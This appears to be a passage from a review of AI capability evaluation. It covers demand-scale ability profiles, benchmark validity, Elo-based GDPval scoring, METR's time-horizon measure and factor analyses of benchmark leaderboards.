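The fitted curve has $a = 4$ and $s = 1$. Suppose the same procedure, also with $s = 1$, gives the model an ability of 2 in natural science, and a new chemistry question requires logical reasoning at level 2 and natural science at level 4. The model would succeed 88% of the time if logical reasoning were the only demand, and 12% of the time if natural science were. This suggests that the model will probably fail because its ability in natural science is too low.

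A model's estimated ability can stay the same even when its average score changes. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, got 62% of the natural-science questions right and had an estimated ability of 4.3. Adding 500 copies of every level-5 question to the test would lower its average below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its estimated ability, would stay the same.

The profiles of the 15 models fit what one would expect from their training. Larger models scored higher on the knowledge scales, while models trained to reason at length scored higher on logical and quantitative reasoning. The reasoning models also did better at modelling other minds, although that result is based on only about 300 questions.

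Ability estimates for the strongest models are less reliable. The battery has few good questions at level 5 and none above it, so any ability estimate above 5 is an extrapolation. The fit also assumes that success falls to zero at level 20, and gives that assumption half the total weight. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* later applied the method to newer models, though not to Claude. It reports almost entirely linear improvement over time, but warns that the missing levels weaken its estimates for the best models.

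### What the benchmarks required

The ratings can explain why one model gets very different scores on benchmarks with the same label. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, 59.1% on the science questions in GPQA and 13.3% on the hard half of OlymMATH. People have cited all four as tests of reasoning. The model's abilities in quantitative reasoning, logical reasoning and abstraction were 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2. A typical GSM8K problem requires levels 2, 1 and 0 of these abilities, while the hard olympiad problems require about 4 and sometimes 5. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easy olympiad problems but far more knowledge of science.

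Zhou and colleagues then checked the 20 benchmarks in their battery against what the designers said they measured. For each claimed ability, they required an average demand of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1, so that the benchmark includes both easier and harder questions. For every other ability, they required an average below 2. No benchmark did well on both requirements, and only five met the first for even one claimed ability.

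| Benchmark | What its designers say it measures | Demands that were high and varied |
|---|---|---|
| LSAT (law-school admission) | Analytical and logical reasoning, reading comprehension | Everyday and social-science knowledge |
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Applied and social-science knowledge |
| MedCalcBench | Medical calculation | Attention |
| TimeQA | Reasoning about when events happened | Everyday knowledge |
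| OmniMath | Olympiad mathematics | Logical reasoning and abstraction, but also attention and identifying relevant information |

Several others were too easy. Date Arithmetic, TimeDial, MCTACO and a set of graduate admission questions made low demands throughout, and GPT-4o scored at least 95% on each.

The MedCalcBench result is a useful warning, since a model could fail that benchmark by overlooking a number in a long patient note. But the verdicts depend on choices that a benchmark's designers could fairly dispute. A benchmark whose questions are all hard in the same way fails the first standard for lack of variety. This is probably why ChemLLMBench fails on natural science, even though the paper describes its demands in that area as high. The team also had to translate each designer's claims into its own 18 scales. None of the scales measures reasoning about time, so the team counted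 TimeQA's claim as one about quantitative and logical reasoning. The mismatch may be partly due to this gap in the scales.

### Predicting success on new questions

If the ratings capture what makes questions hard, they should predict which ones a model will get right. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest on the 18 demands and unguessability. They compared it with two methods that use the question's text: a random forest trained on averaged numerical representations of the words, and an 8-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to predict success. They tested all three on held-out questions from tasks used in training, then on tasks and whole benchmarks excluded from training.

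The table gives the AUC (0.5 for guessing), averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones. The last three rows come from the team's supplementary tests.

| Basis of prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | Larger drop |
| Word representations | 0.81 | 0.74 | Larger drop |
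| Six most informative ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| One overall difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

This is good predictive validity. Once the questions have ratings, training the forest takes about four seconds per model, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned language model. The predicted probabilities were also close to the actual success rates, with an average error of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. The forest's advantage over the text-based methods grew as the questions became less familiar, which suggests that those methods had learned quirks of particular datasets.

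The lower rows give less support to the idea of 18 separate abilities. The team got the overall difficulty rating by asking GPT-4o how hard each question was from 1 to 5. On new benchmarks, that one rating improved on guessing by four fifths as much as all 19 ratings did. Six ratings did nearly as well as 19. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, DeepSeek-V3's full set of ratings reached only 0.67 on new benchmarks, no better than GPT-4o's overall difficulty rating. Much of the forecasting success therefore shows that a language model can distinguish hard questions from easy ones, and the evidence that it can identify why they are hard is weaker.

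Zhou and colleagues would still keep the extra scales, because a scale that adds little for 2024 models may matter for later ones. They point out that separate reasoning scales would have looked unhelpful before reasoning models existed. But keeping scales for this reason makes it hard to discover that one is useless.

*Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales for another purpose, choosing smaller sets of benchmark questions so that testing a model costs less.

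### Do the scales isolate what is hard for a model?

People wrote the rubrics, and questions that few people can answer may not be hard for a model. Few people can answer a graduate-level question about pharmacology, for example, but a model may have been trained on the textbook many times. To test whether the scales track difficulty for models, Zhou and colleagues correlated each scale with success on the questions where its demand was highest. On 14 of the 18 scales, higher demands went with more failures, with correlations stronger than 0.25. The link was weak for social-science knowledge, everyday knowledge and modelling other minds, and success did not show the expected decline for spatial reasoning. The team attributes these four results to a shortage of demanding questions on those scales. That may be right, but an ability score for spatial reasoning does not mean much until someone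 adds such questions.

Questions that demand more of one ability also tend to demand more of others. Ratings for abstraction correlate above 0.8 with those for logical reasoning and metacognition. The team responds that two scales are distinct if one can imagine questions that require one ability and not the other. This settles whether the concepts differ, but the estimates come from the questions actually in the battery.

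The problem remains because the rule for selecting questions excludes only those with a *higher* demand on another ability. A question rated 4 for both logic and abstraction counts towards both curves. If models fail it because of the abstraction, their logic scores fall too. Copying existing level-5 questions leaves an ability score unchanged, as the team says, but replacing them with level-5 questions that have different secondary demands could change it. The team acknowledges in the paper's supplement that the method depends on how demands correlate in the battery. The scores therefore depend on the choice of questions, though not on which other models someone tests.

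Questions that each depend mainly on one ability would help, and so would experiments. For example, a tester could supply the fact that a chemistry question requires and check whether the success rate rises as much as the lower knowledge demand predicts.

### Whether a strength makes up for a weakness

Zhou and colleagues' 2025 preprint illustrates the method with a system whose four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question whose demands on them are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The method predicts failure because the second ability is 2 and the question demands 4. This assumes that a shortfall in one ability is enough to cause failure, even when the other abilities exceed their demands.

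The forecast for the invented chemistry question depends heavily on that assumption. The model had an 88% chance on the logic and a 12% chance on the science. If the weakest ability determines the result, the forecast is 12%. If the two demands are independent and the model must meet both, the chances multiply to about 10%. The geometric mean gives 32% and the ordinary average 50%.

Zhou and colleagues combined the 18 chances and a term for guessing using the same adjustable average that Fourati applied to the AGI score. On familiar questions, the AUC was 0.738 for the geometric mean, 0.741 for the ordinary average and 0.757 for a setting between the two but closer to the geometric mean. They take this as support for giving extra weight to weaknesses. However, the differences are small, and none of these settings resembles the rule behind the preprint's example. With 18 scales, one serious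 weakness barely lowers the geometric mean, so a model with an 88% chance on 17 scales and 12% on the last would get a forecast of 79%.

The DeepSeek model's results suggest a stricter rule, which is to multiply the chances from the three scales. If all three curves have a steepness of 1, the model's chances on a hard olympiad problem with demands of 4 are 62%, 57% and 55%. Their average is 58%, while their product is 20%, much closer to the actual 13.3%. For GSM8K, the product is 88% and the actual score is 90.5%. These results fit the idea that a solver has to get every step right, but two benchmarks and three scales are weak evidence. The random forest learns from the data how the demands interact, so it doesn't need a preset rule for combining them, but nobody can explain its predictions just by reading a profile.

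### Stating the theory of capability

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that every score contains an assumption of this kind and that evaluators should state it. A plain average treats each answer as the model's true performance plus random error. Item response theory treats answers as signs of an underlying ability. A third family of models lists the skills each question needs, such as addition and subtraction for 3 + 4 − 1. The evaluator then has to specify whether a test-taker needs all of the listed skills or whether any one is enough, a choice the demand profiles leave open. A fourth family also allows one skill to depend on another.

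All four originally assumed that errors are random, which is more reasonable for people than for language models. A model can answer a question correctly in one wording and fail it in another, and it may do so consistently. Jo and Wilson therefore add a term for wording. For the plain average, the result on question $i$ becomes

$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's true performance on the question, $s(x_i)$ is the shift caused by the particular wording $x_i$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random error. With only one wording, nobody can separate the first two terms. Adding more questions may not help either, because the same people usually write all of them in a similar style. The remedy is to ask each question in several ways, on the assumption that the shifts average out to zero over natural wordings.

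Demand ratings cannot solve this problem. Zhou and colleagues note that two similar wordings of a question would normally receive the same levels even if a model answers them differently.

Jo and Wilson applied the four theories to seven small open models on eight tasks, half of them from BIG-Bench Hard, using reworded versions of the questions. Conclusions about accuracy had differed, and sometimes conflicted, when they relied on single wordings, so they pooled the results across wordings and estimated the remaining uncertainty. The average and item response theory then ranked the models in much the same order. But one Qwen model that was equally accurate on two tasks received a lower ability estimate on the sarcasm task, "Snarks", because that task's questions were easier.

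The estimates from the two skill-based theories differed more. Under the simpler theory, poor results on film recommendations had to lower a model's score for social reasoning. The other theory included an extra skill, knowledge of the world, which could explain those results instead. Under this theory, the social reasoning score was markedly higher, even though both analyses used the same answers. Jo and Wilson chose the skills themselves as a demonstration, so neither estimate is strong evidence about these models, but the example shows that a sub-capability score can depend on which other sub-capabilities the evaluator includes.

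They do not recommend one theory for every purpose, and they accept that a simple average can be convenient for developers who need quick feedback. Evaluators would use their proposed "Evaluation Card" to state what a higher score means, how the tasks relate to skills, which sources of variation they averaged over, and whether the conclusions hold under another plausible theory. Zhou and colleagues' rubrics already specify in unusual detail how tasks relate to skills. Their ability profiles have not yet been tested under another theory, which would mean re-estimating the abilities under several rules for combining demands and checking whether the same strengths and weaknesses appear.

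## Benchmarks of paid work and task length: measuring without named parts

Rating every question on 18 demand scales takes a lot of work, and some benchmark designers don't break the work they want to measure into named abilities. They collect samples of that work and score each piece as a whole. Two well-known examples are GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, and the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR that expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete.

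### The case for testing whole tasks

In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer who gives applicants a test with blocks need not care what the test measures, as long as it predicts how well they do the job. An employer who has applicants do a day of the actual job needs even less theory. The work combines the abilities it requires, so an applicant who writes well but can't add will hand in a bad budget. The employer therefore doesn't have to decide whether planning is one ability or several, or how far good writing makes up for bad arithmetic.

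The same argument applies to AI models, and the earlier cases strengthen it. The SuperGLUE paper never explained how causal reasoning contributes to language understanding, and benchmarks labelled "reasoning" ranked models in much the same order as knowledge benchmarks did. A designer who leaves out sub-capabilities therefore loses little established knowledge, and doesn't have to defend a list of parts or a set of weights.

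Whole-task scores have also settled large questions about methods without a theory of hearing or sight. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives two examples. In 1987, a speech benchmark from the American defence research agency DARPA showed that the best AI of the day did no better than simple statistical methods, and that result helped bring on a long decline in funding. In 2012, a neural network easily beat other programs on ImageNet and started the boom in deep learning.

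Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist interviewed in the article, has written a book on benchmarks. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" and believes they are fundamentally broken but fixable. ImageNet fits both parts of that view because it showed which model was best more reliably than it predicted how well any model would do on other images.

Anyone who uses a whole-task score to judge how well a model will do elsewhere has to show that the tasks are a fair sample of the work and that the scores predict performance outside the test.

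### How GDPval and the time horizon work

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, describes GDPval as a benchmark of the quality of paid professional work. On the leaderboard that Zhu studied, judges compare two models' outputs and choose the better one, and the leaderboard's operator turns the choices into Elo ratings, a system that chess players use. In the usual Elo formula, the chance that judges prefer model $A$ to model $B$ depends on the gap between their ratings:

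$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means that judges should prefer $A$ 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. This is the item response curve with a rival model in place of an item. The scale has no maximum and no threshold for work that is good enough to use, so the least bad budget still gets the highest rating even if every model's budget contains a serious error.

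The time horizon has a more meaningful unit. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe a version with 228 tasks, broadly from software engineering, such as writing a function or training a classifier. A program scores the result of each task. METR times software engineers as they attempt a task, typically with about four attempts per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's "human time". For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's figure.

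Each model then attempts the tasks several times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success, $p$, to the human time, $t$:

$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects the model's ability, and $\beta$ is how sharply success falls each time the task doubles in length. The 50% time horizon is the value of $t$, the time a human needs for a task, at which the model succeeds half the time, so $\log_2 t = \alpha/\beta$.

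A model with a 60-minute horizon and a $\beta$ of 0.6 should complete 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. If a user needs it to succeed 80% of the time, the horizon shrinks to 12 minutes. A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't justify trusting a model with an hour's work. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the model takes, because METR leaves that time out of the calculation.

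METR (2026) reports that, in its original data, the leading models' horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. They found that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. That increase is 4.75 doublings, which would have taken 33 months at the old pace but took about 20. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

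Human times are least reliable for the long tasks. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

The 27-hour figure applies to tasks with checkable answers. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's November update also included work that requires judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on hard-to-score tasks too, but a horizon measured on software cannot show how large that improvement is.

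### Do benchmarks of work measure something separate?

If tests of paid work capture an ability that exam-style benchmarks miss, the scores might show it. Zhu looked for it in the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests all models with the same harness, as it stood on 6 July 2026. After Zhu removed models and benchmarks with too few results, 421 model configurations and twelve benchmarks remained. (A configuration is a model at one reasoning setting, so the same model can appear several times.)

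Zhu classed four of the twelve benchmarks as economic: GDPval; Terminal-Bench v2.1, in which a model operates a computer through its command line; τ³-Banking, a set of multi-step banking procedures; and τ²-Bench, in which a model uses tools while talking to a simulated customer. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve, and the main results come from those.

The benchmarks ranked models similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. The economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance. Release date explained about half of the variation in models' scores on that factor.

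Developers of leading models rarely publish parameter counts, so Zhu corrected for release date in the way that Kearns had corrected for model size. The first factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points, to 59.6%. Zhu had predicted a drop of at least 15 points, but the near miss means little because Zhu acknowledges having set that threshold after misreading Kearns's results. More importantly, the 95% interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so 96 configurations were too few to measure it well. With one configuration per model, the drop was 24.1 points.

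Newer models are better, so correcting for release date removes progress along with everything else that changed over time. The correction is still useful for choosing between models released in the same month, since their release dates cannot explain a difference between them.

After the correction, Zhu tested whether the economic benchmarks formed a separate factor. Zhu had decided in advance to choose the number of factors by parallel analysis, the comparison with random data that Kearns also used. This method gave one factor for all twelve benchmarks, so the hypothesis of a separate economic factor failed.

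When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the four economic benchmarks did group together, all loading mainly on the first factor (0.50 to 1.01). Two other benchmarks also loaded mainly on that factor. One was a harder set of Terminal-Bench tasks (0.82), which Zhu's original plan had counted as economic. The other was AA-Omniscience (0.69), a test of factual knowledge that penalises invented answers. Its loading was higher than those of τ³-Banking and τ²-Bench, which is hard to explain if the factor represents skill at paid work.

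### Better forecasts from several factors

In a second test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and used the other eleven to predict its scores for models that had been left out when fitting the formula.

| Basis of prediction | Share of variance explained, economic benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Release date and scale | 0.459 |
| First factor alone | 0.110 |
| Average of the other benchmarks | 0.771 |
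| Three factors | 0.808 |
| Three factors and details of the model | 0.800 |

The three factors did slightly better than the plain average, reducing squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), an improvement that is probably not due to chance. The first factor did very badly on its own, although it is supposed to hold most of what the benchmarks share. The plain average is a much better single number than the first factor, so it is the right standard of comparison.

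The result depends on the prediction method. The two best methods were linear, meaning they multiply each factor by a weight and add the results. Zhu also tried random forests and gradient boosting, which repeatedly split the models into groups and predict a value for each group. With these methods, the three factors did worse than the plain average on all four economic benchmarks. The random forest's squared error rose by 0.23, about six times the linear methods' gain.

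Zhu notes that the tree-based methods were also less accurate with the plain average. The small sample most likely explains the reversal, because splitting 96 configurations by three factors leaves few in each group, whereas a linear method has only a few weights to estimate. If so, the reversal is weak evidence against the extra factors. But Zhu's plan had not specified a method, and the finding is less certain than the interval suggests because it holds for one family of methods and reverses for another.

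Taking the linear result at face value, the two tests still seem to disagree. They can both be right because parallel analysis requires a much larger effect. Suppose the four economic benchmarks share a minor ability that accounts for 16% of the variance in each. Together that makes

$$4 \times 0.16 = 0.64$$

or about two thirds of the variance of a single benchmark. With 96 configurations, a second factor had to exceed 1.57 to beat chance, and the largest candidate in Zhu's data reached 0.91. Parallel analysis would therefore miss the invented ability. Someone predicting GDPval could still use it, because the other three economic benchmarks would contain some information about it.

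The tests also had different purposes, as the first checked whether the economic benchmarks are distinct from the rest and the second checked whether one number summarises all the benchmarks. Three factors improved the predictions for the eight other benchmarks too, by an average of 0.048, so the extra information is not specific to paid work. Zhu also kept the other economic benchmarks among the predictors, and acknowledges that hiding all four at once would have been a stricter test.

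The failed hypothesis doesn't undermine GDPval's purpose, because a benchmark can sample paid work without assuming that the work requires a separate ability. The 77% figure is a bigger problem. If an average of other benchmarks reproduces most of the differences between models, a test of paid work is worth running only if it predicts something other than benchmark scores, such as how useful clients find a model's output. Zhu had no such data. The nearest evidence Zhu cites is a study by Wan and colleagues, in which benchmarks built around occupations predicted GDPval scores at least as well as generic benchmarks did in most comparisons. However, the study covered only ten models, and GDPval is itself a benchmark.

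### Does human time measure difficulty for a model?

Zhu's results give some support to summarising models with a single number. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* does this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The index can draw on almost any benchmark, but its points don't correspond to a known amount of work. METR's horizon covers fewer kinds of task but is easier to interpret because it is measured in time.

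Nguyen and Fithian call this use of an outside unit "capability anchoring". They list five questions to answer about such a measure, and test the last two on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models.

| Question | Answer for METR's tasks |
|---|---|
| Do the tasks represent the real work? | Assumed |
| Do one ability per model and one difficulty per task describe the results well? | Assumed |
| Does human time have a clear and consistent meaning, and did METR measure it well? | Assumed |
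| Does human time predict how hard tasks are for models? | Yes overall, but weakly between 2 and 30 minutes |
| Does the same proportional increase always mean the same improvement? | No |

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible curve $f$, estimated from the data:

$$\theta_i = f(\log_2 T_i) + \text{error}$$

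Here $\theta_i$ is task $i$'s difficulty for models and $T_i$ is its human time. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that flat section, longer tasks were barely harder for models, so a small gain in ability could raise a model's horizon several times over. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

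The flexible curve predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the straight line did on all twelve of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. It mainly changed the estimates for models of GPT-4's generation, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models in the data, the two methods give nearly the same estimates. The flat stretch therefore casts more doubt on the size of some earlier jumps than on the size of recent ones.

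Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability, $\alpha$, instead of its horizon. After rescaling, these values matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$), and more closely than the improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore represent general ability at software tasks well, but the length of those tasks less accurately.

Outside software, the time a task takes a person can be a poor guide to its difficulty for AI. METR found that this time correlated only weakly with models' success at understanding videos, and Mertens and colleagues found much the same across a wide range of job tasks. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that robotics may need a different unit. Picking up an egg takes a person a second but could be harder for a robot than carrying a crate across a warehouse. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason to assume that the straight-line relationship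 continues for tasks longer than METR's current ones, which last up to about 30 hours.

ErnestScribbler (2026) has since examined one of the questions they set aside, how well METR measured human time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reran the analysis treating the human times as uncertain. METR averages only the successful attempts, which makes tasks look quicker than they are when many people fail. Accounting for the failures raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

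The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that multiplies every human time by the same amount also multiplies every horizon by the same amount, so their ratios and the doubling time stay the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. For example, if METR recruited its best engineers for its hardest tasks, it would understate how long those tasks take an ordinary engineer, and the true trend would be steeper. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

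### What task length leaves unexplained

Nguyen and Fithian's data also suggest that a whole-task measure misses differences between tasks of the same length. When a model attempted the same task several times, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. The figure would have been about 60% if the attempts were independent and the odds of success depended only on human time and the model's overall ability. Models therefore tend to be consistently good at some tasks and consistently bad at others of the same length. A 50% success rate at four hours may mean that a model can reliably do about half of the four-hour tasks, and that which half depends on something other than length.

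METR's measure leaves that something unnamed. Like an ARC-AGI-3 score, a horizon does not show whether a model failed because it lacked a fact, lost track of its plan or misread the instructions. A demand profile like those described in the previous section would at least suggest a cause.

The lack of named parts also makes it harder to draw conclusions about work the benchmark does not include. A model that completes a 27-hour programming task might fail at a two-hour lease negotiation, and task length gives no reason to expect either result. If both tasks were known to depend on, say, keeping track of conflicting demands, success at one would be a reason to expect success at the other. Otherwise, a forecaster has to assume that the new work resembles the old in whatever way matters. Naming an ability does not guarantee that it will carry over, as the medical exams showed, but it makes the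 assumption specific enough to check.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, called METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Epoch AI cautions that the recent acceleration in several measures of AI progress may not extend to work that is hard to check. Programming and mathematics are easy to score automatically, which makes them natural targets for both reinforcement learning and benchmarks.

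Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the horizons with data from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the horizons he estimated for METR-style tasks were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own staff's work and 41 times as long as Google's. These multiples are rough because he derived his horizons from models' scores on Epoch AI's index instead of using METR's measurements. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete. If a fifth of the requests in a workplace were impossible, no model could exceed 80% at any length. Even so, only a large error would explain a gap of that size, and one would expect a gap in this direction if real requests are messier than tasks with a scoring program.

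In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 realistic tasks based on its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that they could not yet do its staff's jobs (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index. Those two may still be the most capable models available, as the index ranks them, because it compares models with each other and has no score at which one becomes employable.
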